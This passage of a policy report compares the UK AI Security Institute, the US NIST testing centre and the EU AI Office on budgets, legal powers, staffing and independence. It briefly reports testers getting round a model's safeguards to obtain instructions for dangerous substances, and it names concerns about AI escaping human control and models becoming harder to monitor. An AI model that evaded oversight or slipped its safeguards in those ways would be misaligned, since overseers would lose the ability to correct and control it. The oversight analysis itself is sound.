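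The gap between open-weight and closed models is easier to use when it is measured in months rather than scores. If an open-weight model released in June does as well as a closed model released in January, it is five months behind. The comparison is fair only if testers give both models similar tasks, tools and computing time. That is easier for a team that tests both itself than for an outsider collecting published scores.

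The midpoint of the range fell by about a third, from eight months to five and a half. But the two ranges overlap, and the newer one comes from two open-weight models, so the true change may be smaller.

Because of this gap, when a closed model first shows a dangerous hacking skill, officials may have about half a year to repair vulnerable systems before anyone can download a model with the same skill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish downloadable models, which are difficult to control once released. The institute can test these models without anyone's permission.

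### The October 2026 budget package

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out new public money for security and a contribution from two developers.

| Purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Public money |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Public money |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Public money |
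| Centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million | Public money |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Public money |
| Use of AI models by the AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £200 million | Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic |

The institute's £120 million is on top of its existing funding. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the sum as $161 million. Before the Budget, a Cabinet Office spokesperson had already called the institute the best-funded body of its kind in the world, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Prime Minister's Office has since cited a figure of £500 million, but just under a quarter of that is for the institute, and the rest covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

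How much testing the new money buys depends on how long it has to last. Suppose the institute spends it over three years, at £40 million a year, and each specialist costs £200,000 a year including pension, office and support staff. Another hundred specialists would cost £20 million a year, leaving £20 million for computing, secure premises and experiments. A biology trial with 870 participants would take up to $10.8 million, or about £8 million, of that. The three years and the £200,000 are assumptions, but unless they are far too low, the institute would probably find it harder to recruit another hundred qualified people than to pay for the work.

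### What the companies' credits do to independence

The money from OpenAI and Anthropic is up to £200 million in credits for using their models, not cash. The companies set the prices of their own models, so the credits probably cost them less than their face value. The credits are for the AI Biosecurity Lab, not the AI Security Institute, whose additional money is public.

The lab's position is riskier, because the credits could be worth twice as much as its public funding. The Treasury describes the lab's job as using AI to detect and track biological threats. In that work, the main danger of relying on two suppliers is that the lab could build its methods around models that later become expensive or unavailable. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will also be partners, which may reduce this danger a little.

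The credits would create a conflict of interest if the lab also assessed whether its suppliers' models help people make weapons. METR accepts free tokens from companies it assesses, but it needs them mainly for the assessments. The lab would need its credits for all its other work, so it would have more to lose by offending a supplier. The Treasury's plan does not mention uplift trials. If ministers later ask the lab to run them, they could avoid most of the problem by paying for the models in those trials with public money, or by having the institute draw the conclusions.

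Ministers who accept the credits also decide whether to regulate the companies that provide them, which could create a conflict of interest even if the lab never tests a model.

### Testing by agreement

Voluntary access has failed before. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report by a parliamentary committee, which found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the government to name any developer that had refused, since companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit.

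The interruption in September 2026 happened because the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute got its access back after 17 days. The institute's timetable allows one to two weeks for a standard assessment, so a 17-day delay could use up all the time before a release.

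A developer that does provide a model does not have to act on the results. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including ways to get instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the exchange, in which the minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. This is limited evidence of recklessness, because testers with enough time find some way round almost any safeguard. To judge the release fairly, we would need to know how much skill and effort the methods took, and whether Anthropic blocked them before launch. If the institute had judged the model too dangerous to release, it could only have advised Anthropic to wait.

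Ministers had been asked in January how the government could delay or prohibit a model that the institute considered a serious risk for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan (2026) answered that the government believes in regulating AI at the point of use, through the laws for each sector. A hospital that uses AI, for example, has to follow the rules for medicine. Those laws do little about a general-purpose model before anyone has used it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also found gaps in this approach, because many regulators deal with some harms from AI and no single body co-ordinates the regulators.

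### The case for legal powers

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, made one such call in July. *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (MLex, 2026) reports that the group praises the AI Security Institute's technical skill but finds it disconnected from regulatory action. The group wants a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm.

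The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November. It listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to see models, independently verify companies' safety claims and halt a release. The committee believes voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about safety. It thinks a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. At present, developers make most of those decisions for their own models.

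The committee's three worries call for different powers, and none of the powers would be complete.

| Power | Problem it would address | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| See a model before its British release | Refusals like those of 2024 | A developer could launch late in Britain, or use the model only inside the company |
| Demand reports of incidents | Companies that keep accidents quiet | Officials would still rely on the company to notice them |
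| Stop a British release | Disagreement over whether a model is safe | People abroad, including attackers, could still use it |

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and he read parts of the letter to members of Parliament the next day. The institute believes, while remaining highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to a transcript from the committee's chair (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

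*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes the directors, who write that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend. They also see no reliable evidence that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. To show how far companies already use AI to build AI, the institute noted that OpenAI had valued the September use of its research agents at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

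The passages that Burnham read out contain no request for legal powers. They make the matter more urgent, but they also show that a power to stop releases would be hard to use. If nobody can show that a safety technique will work on the next model, an official has no clear pass mark and would have to rely on judgement. The committee put the lack of defined risk thresholds first among its ten gaps. A government that wanted to block models would need to define those thresholds early, but it could use a power to demand access without them.

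One of the principles Burnham set out in response is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories. Burnham told the committee that this had come partly from direct conversations with the companies, including Anthropic. The government asked the companies to be transparent but placed no new duty on them.

### The case against, and the dependence on Washington

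A week after that session the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to submit frontier models for independent testing before release. He argued that no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. In September Narayan (2026) had told the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm, which would not necessarily require a law.

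The fear of losing access has some merit. The committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the best models, so Parliament has little leverage over them other than access to the British market. Officials also worry that the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. A company may speak more freely to researchers who cannot punish it, and might become less open if it expected the institute to pass its findings to a regulator.

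The available figures suggest that a British law would have a moderate effect on model releases. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU, which regulates AI more heavily. If a British law had a similar effect to EU regulation, developers would delay or withhold about four more releases in every hundred. A comparison of two markets can't show that regulation caused the difference, and it doesn't measure what the institute would lose before release. But it gives little support to the idea that developers would abandon a country of Britain's size over a testing requirement. Liam Byrne notes that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

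The government had sought something like these powers in October, in a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith, who opposes the clause, says it would let ministers inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. It could apply to a developer if an energy company or data centre uses its model, because the developer would then count as a critical supplier. The clause is narrower than a duty to test every frontier model before release, but it could easily cover a widely used model. The bill had not passed by the end of November, and the Prime Minister's Office did not mention these powers when it summarised the bill on the 30th.

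The September interruption weakens Reynolds's argument, because the institute lost its access for 17 days even though it regulated no one. It isn't a strong argument for a British law either, because the request came from the White House. With a legal duty in Britain, American companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments and would more likely have obeyed their own. A law would be more useful against a company that preferred not to share.

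Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that the institute do more work that doesn't require early access. For example, it could help set the requirements that British testing firms must meet to assess AI in critical infrastructure, or develop ways to trace what AI agents do and verify who controls them. This work would make the institute less vulnerable to a decision in Washington, but it would not help ministers learn, before release, what the next American model can do.

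## The US centre for AI testing: mandate, budget and independence

The American government also has a unit that tests AI models. It belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Many of the leading developers are American, so the US centre is better placed than the British institute to get early access to their models. But its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

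### Three names and a changing mission

The centre began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it. According to MeriTalk, it survived the change to the Trump administration. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its mission towards national security and foreign competitors.

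By October 2026 the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST has adopted it more widely. NIST's web page *Super intelligence*, first published in 2017, had taken that title by the end of September 2026. No law establishes the centre, so an administration can rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress.

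Most of its current tasks come from the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, sorts them into four kinds of work:

1. Bring experts on the most advanced AI into government.
2. Develop evaluations and standards, for instance to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons.
3. Monitor AI around the world and run the evaluations on new models.
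4. Share the findings, help shape international standards and work with industry.

The plan sets out what agencies should do, but it does not bind them legally and came with no money for the centre.

### What the centre tests

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes automated tests of programming, reasoning and mathematics, and tests of dangerous skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, which the centre co-ordinates with other agencies. The centre also tests new Chinese models soon after they appear, and checks whether AI agents can resist attacks tailored to them.

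The centre tests American models by agreement with their developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. ExecutiveGov reports that developers often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from across the government can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings, both of which a non-profit like METR would find hard to offer. A test of whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon, for example, may depend on knowledge that only a few cleared government scientists have.

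In one published evaluation from 2025, the centre compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks in areas from software engineering to cybersecurity. GovConExec's *NIST Review* reports that the DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and that the centre considered them a risk to application developers, consumers and national security.

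The comparison is useful to a company choosing a model, and other testers can check much of it because the DeepSeek models are open-weight. But it is partly a comparison of older models with newer ones, since the oldest DeepSeek model came out about seven months before GPT-5. The result also suited the centre's parent, the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology abroad. And showing that American models are better than Chinese ones doesn't establish how dangerous the American ones are.

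### What a full testing centre would cost

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in 2026 what the centre would need to carry out its tasks. It spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing estimates with the British institute's figures. It wants Congress to spend more on the centre, but it explains its method in enough detail for others to check.

The estimate starts with the cost of one employee, about $351,000 a year. The think tank takes a salary of $195,200, the top of the government's ordinary pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and NIST's shared services. NIST itself spends a similar $1.78 for every dollar of salary.

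The think tank then works out the cost of the four kinds of work and adds support staff, overhead, contracts and computing. In the table below, the first four amounts and the total are the think tank's. The other figures are calculated from its percentages and its cost per employee.

| Part of the budget | Cost per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
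| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support staff | $12.7 million | 36 |
| Overhead (10% of all staff costs) | $6.5 million | |
| Contracts and grants (10% of staff and overhead) | $7.1 million | |
| Computing (8% of staff and overhead) | $5.7 million | |
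| Total | $84.0 million | 184 |

Staff account for more than three-quarters of the total. Nearly half of the 148 people in the four workstreams would write tests and standards, and only 39 would run the tests and follow developments elsewhere. Running the tests is still skilled work, because it includes elicitation and reading transcripts.

A limited centre would cost $26 million a year, enough for about 57 people by the same formula. It could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, and do basic research on how other countries use AI. It would hold two meetings a year with outside organisations and send a small team to international standards bodies. It could not work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or help industry prepare for security incidents involving AI.

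Parts of the estimate are probably too high. The think tank says it assumed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, but its $84 million total requires about one for every four. At the stated ratio, the full centre would cost $74 million to $79 million. The 1.8 multiplier already covers much of NIST's overhead, so the extra 10% may count some costs twice. But the think tank also uses the same salary for everyone, which it acknowledges is too low for senior researchers, whom companies pay far more.

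### Is 8% enough for computing?

The full centre would have $5.7 million a year for computing. That would pay for testing about 237 models a year on METR's 80-hour tasks, which, as noted earlier, cost $24,000 in tokens per model. The centre would need to test far fewer models than that.

But testers need longer tasks as models improve. If the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling every 131 days, and the cost of tokens rises in proportion, the same test would cost about $166,000 per model after one year and $1.1 million after two. The computing budget would cover 34 models after one year and five after two. The centre would also need computing for other tests and for elicitation.

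Falling token prices would offset some of this growth. American developers may also let the centre use their models for free, as they do for METR. Chinese developers have no such agreements with the centre, so it must supply its own computing power to run their downloadable models. An allowance of 8% therefore looks like enough for a first year of routine tests, but probably too little after that.

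The mistake would not change the total much, because staff cost far more than computing. If the centre needed four times as much computing, its budget would rise from $84 million to about $101 million.

### How long do tests last?

The think tank also assumes that most tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". The centre could therefore hire many engineers at the start and later move them to other work, such as running the tests.

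Recent AI testing contradicts this. METR had to add longer software tasks twice in 2026. Models can now break the British institute's hardest hacking test, and most written biology tests become too easy within months.

The tests that matter most to a security agency measure the most dangerous skills in the newest models, and these tests become outdated fastest. Others last longer. A test that is too easy for the best American models may still distinguish between Chinese models that are several months behind, and a check for political censorship doesn't become easier as models become more capable. The software that runs the tests can also remain useful after the questions are outdated.

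If the centre has to keep replacing its evaluations, the $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards becomes a permanent cost. If it had planned to move half of its 70 developers to other work after the first wave, it would have to hire 35 more people for that work, at about $16 million a year including overhead, contracts and computing. The think tank's total is therefore more likely to be too low than too high if the centre wants to keep up with new models over several years.

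### The money so far

Congress gave the centre "up to $10,000,000" for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST could legally have spent less. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology. The Institute for Progress adds half of the loan to the appropriation and puts the centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million.

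The president requested $27 million for 2027, according to the think tank. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), describes an increase from $11 million to $28 million. Either sum would pay for the limited centre. The administration prepared its request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, and in the think tank's view the request does not reflect how urgent the problem has become since.

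The next table converts the sums under discussion into staff, using the think tank's cost of about $456,000 per person with everything included.

| Annual sum | Where it comes from | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 appropriation | 22 |
| $15 million | 2026 appropriation and half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill | 44 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 |
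| $84 million | Full centre | 184 |
| $100 million | Amendment that the House bill's sponsor withdrew | 219 |

Congress has been slow to decide on the request. In April 2026 a group of House members urged the appropriations committee to fund NIST's AI work fully, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The committee approved its spending bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). There is no sign that the Senate has since agreed to a version or that the bill has become law.

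In early September, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a short-term funding package. Such packages normally hold agencies to roughly the previous year's spending. In November, the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year.

The think tank suggests that the administration could move money to AI testing from NIST's other research, since NIST's leaders control much of that budget. This would be harder in 2027, because the president's request would cut funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House committee's version would cut it slightly further.

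It also proposes a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work, for example by paying for fellowships. That could help with recruitment. But if AI companies paid for fellowships at the centre, it would depend partly on the companies it tests.

### The House bill

The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would give the centre a legal basis and a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The June 2026 draft would authorise up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The centre would expire five years after the bill became law.

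The bill would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries as high as the vice-president's. It could hire any number of other staff, but at ordinary government pay. Fifteen is about a tenth of the 148 people the think tank assigns to the four kinds of work.

Developers would take part voluntarily. The centre would need their consent to publish information they provided, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate them. These terms might encourage companies to share more. But if the centre found from a company's data that a model was dangerous, a state regulator could not act on that evidence. The centre's director could choose whether to publish an evaluation.

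Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed removing the limit on expert hires. He withdrew both amendments, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. Committee chairman Brian Babin said funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he also worried about undermining the bill's later progress.

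The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June by 29 votes to none. Its official record shows that members added to the centre's duties but not its funding. The centre would also have to develop standards for AI agents, support research into how models reach their answers, and assess how far AI can do AI research by itself. A Democratic amendment on repaying loans was withdrawn.

That vote is the last action listed in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless both chambers pass the bill within weeks, Obernolte will have to reintroduce it.

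He has also sponsored a much broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would give the centre $300 million over three years, the same $100 million a year that Obernolte withdrew from the narrower bill. But it would also override many state AI laws, which safety advocates, labour groups and Democrats immediately opposed. The centre's best chance of a large budget therefore depends on one of the most disputed proposals in American AI policy.

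### How American spending compares with Britain's

The think tank calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to the work as Britain does. The figure shows how much higher a priority Britain gives the work, but it is a poor guide to how much the United States needs to spend, because testing a model takes the same number of engineers whatever the size of the government.

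It is better to compare the amounts themselves. If $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, that budget is around $80 million, close to the think tank's $84 million for a full American centre. By the think tank's formula, an American centre with 100 technical staff, about as many as the British institute has, would cost roughly $57 million a year, including support staff.

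The centre's $10 million does not include what other agencies contribute. Experts from across the government take part in its security tests, and the 2026 spending agreement set aside at least $55 million for NIST's wider AI research and measurement. But those experts have other jobs, and the centre can't direct them as it can its own staff. In the weeks after Claude Mythos Preview came out, the White House hastily assembled a task force, while the agency that protects American infrastructure from hackers still did not have access to the model.

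### Leadership and published results

The centre struggled with staff turnover in 2026, a problem that more money would not have solved. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the government hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run both organisations. Other staff have also left.

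This turnover makes hiring harder. A researcher considering a government job that pays a fraction of a company salary will want to know who will run the centre in six months and what work it will do.

In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That description is too broad, because by early December NIST's public list of the centre's work included a report on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of models. The list also included a draft on how to run uplift studies, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

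Most of these entries have no visible date, so the centre may have started publishing again after the Associated Press asked about it. The recent evaluations on the list that name a model cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The centre's guidance and these results are useful, but Americans can't learn from them what their government has found in the models that most of them use.

### The unpublished testing framework

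The government has also kept its rules for testing new models secret. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump told agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out the order's terms. Developers can work with the government to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, they can give government evaluators up to 30 days with it before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order requires the government to protect the models and the companies' secrets, and rules out mandatory licensing.

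A White House official told Axios that the framework was finished by its deadline and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 3 August 2026). On 4 August, the White House reviewed the framework with leading companies, which agreed to take part. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still secret.

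According to the details reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. But a review before release would be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, while the developer of a closed model can still add safeguards or switch it off.

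There are good reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train their models to pass, and a detailed list of dangerous skills might help an attacker. The June order allows the government to classify its process for deciding which models to cover. But the government could publish the definition of a covered model, the length of a review and the number of models it has tested, none of which would reveal any test questions.

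Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" get early access. A small developer can't easily tell whether its next model will qualify for review. Larger competitors know more because they attended the meeting and some commented on the draft.

Thirty days is longer than the one to two weeks the British institute allows for a standard assessment, but it is still short for a centre of this size. If three developers submitted models in the same month, the centre could assign about seven of its 22 staff to each, counting managers and support staff. It would have to rely heavily on other agencies or run only its quickest tests.

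### Closer to the White House

In April, the month the first director was dismissed, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information, adds that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

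Supporters of this arrangement argue that test results are useless if nobody with power reads them. A White House official told The Information that poor co-ordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to those who decide AI policy. Supporters also hope that the centre would gain prominence and money, which is plausible, since it has struggled to get either as a unit inside a standards agency. Being closer to policymakers could also help because a test that finds a dangerous hacking skill may require a decision within days.

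Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. The administration has left companies largely to police themselves, including under September's White House Accord, and has not explained how it will check that they keep their promises. An unfavourable finding about a leading American model would make that policy harder to defend. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hopes to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in charge.

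The centre was never fully independent of the administration, because the commerce secretary is a political appointee who can dismiss its director. The British institute is also part of a government, and its directors wrote directly to the prime minister about the risks they saw. The American arrangement is more worrying because it is informal and the centre publishes so little about American models. If a White House official asked staff to soften a conclusion, there might be no record of the request and no published test results to compare with the final version.

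The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is also part of the executive branch, but it crash-tests cars and publishes the data. A president could still put pressure on the agency, but outsiders could use the data to challenge a misleading conclusion. Some AI test results are too dangerous to publish in full, so the closest equivalent might be to publish a summary and give the complete results to a congressional committee.

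Obernolte's bill would give the centre some of the benefits of being closer to the White House without moving anyone there. It would include the centre's director in White House discussions of AI policy and allow the director to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. It would also require a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget, staffing gaps and any new AI capabilities that could affect national security. But it would not require the centre to show Congress its evaluations of particular models.

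The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a bigger change, in which the Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research centre, a type of independent organisation that works for an agency over the long term. The laboratory could hire as flexibly as a private employer, which would ease the problem of low government pay. Its scientists would also be somewhat more independent of the White House, although the department would still control its funding.

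## The EU AI Office: a regulator that hires and buys expertise

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Unlike the British and American centres, which can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees, it can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. But its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, fewer than half as many as the British institute's technical staff, so it also relies on outside scientists and contractors.

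### What the AI Act lets the office do

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These extra duties apply because such models may pose "systemic risks", such as escaping human control or helping people make biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

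Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains the office's powers over these developers.

| Article | What the office can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check whether a developer complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
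| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If the developer breaks the rules or refuses information or access |

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Before demanding access or ordering changes, the office may hold a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

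Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them for another year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. In its official answers on the Act, the Commission lists requests for information, access for evaluations, orders to reduce risks, and fines among the powers that took effect that day. The Commission still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", the informal discussions it has held with developers since 2025.

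Article 91 is the only one of these powers that the office is known to have used. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that over 30 companies received requests.

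In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

There is no public sign of an evaluation under Article 92 or of a fine. In November, the think tank Pour Demain and two other groups urged the EU in an open letter to follow its questions with evaluations and fines if necessary. After four months, it is too early to call this a failure. When the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Christoph points out, though, that the team behind those cases was larger and had years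 of experience in competition law.

### Where the powers run out

The break-in at Hugging Face showed that the office may have trouble acting on what happens inside a company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the office could punish a break-in that began during a test. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the office should at least know that one is coming. But its powers may be weakest while a company is using a new model internally, the period that embedded evaluators most want to examine.

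The office also has to know what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Article 91 could still help the office get information where other outsiders have failed. For example, the office could demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment and withheld from a British parliamentary committee, if it needed that evidence to check whether Anthropic complies with the Act. Anthropic's objection that competitors might benefit would carry less weight, because the office must keep trade secrets confidential.

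### The office's own staff

Before the powers took effect, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure of 36. The two counts may include different kinds of staff, or some people may have left.

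A second unit deals with regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units have 71 people combined and that the Commission expects about 40 more contract posts across both during 2027. If the office fills all of them and nobody leaves, it will have about 111 people for this work. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

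The two units now have a little over two people for each of the more than 30 developers they supervise. Only some of these developers have models with systemic risk, so not all need the same attention. But the staff also have other duties, which now include overseeing AI products made by the developer of the underlying model, such as its own chatbot.

The office began with less money than its British counterpart: €46.5 million (about $55 million) against £100 million ($135 million), according to figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, cited in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The real gap is, if anything, larger, because the office also has to write guidance, answer complaints and enforce the law, while the British institute can spend most of its money on research and testing.

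### The scientific panel and the Joint Research Centre

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission appointed 60 people, who had held their first meeting by the start of August 2026. They can warn the office of a systemic risk, which gives it grounds to evaluate a model under Article 92. They also advise on testing methods and on which models to classify as posing systemic risk. The panel's expertise ranges from capability evaluation and hacking to measuring the computing power used in training, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), a German research institute with two scientists on the panel.

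Panel members keep their other jobs. One, Mantas Mazeika, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety in the United States (CAIS, 2026). This lets the office consult people who might never become officials in Brussels. But a part-time adviser can't spend three weeks adjusting a model's tools and reading its transcripts unless the Commission appoints and pays them for that evaluation. The panel is better suited to reviewing a test plan or challenging a conclusion than to doing the testing.

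The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. His job includes supporting the office's work on testing models.

Further help comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service. In February 2026, nine people from the AI Office and two from the centre published a paper in the journal *Science* on how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises their method, which applies the three steps of proportionality, a basic principle of EU law:

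1. Suitability: does the test provide enough information about a specific risk?
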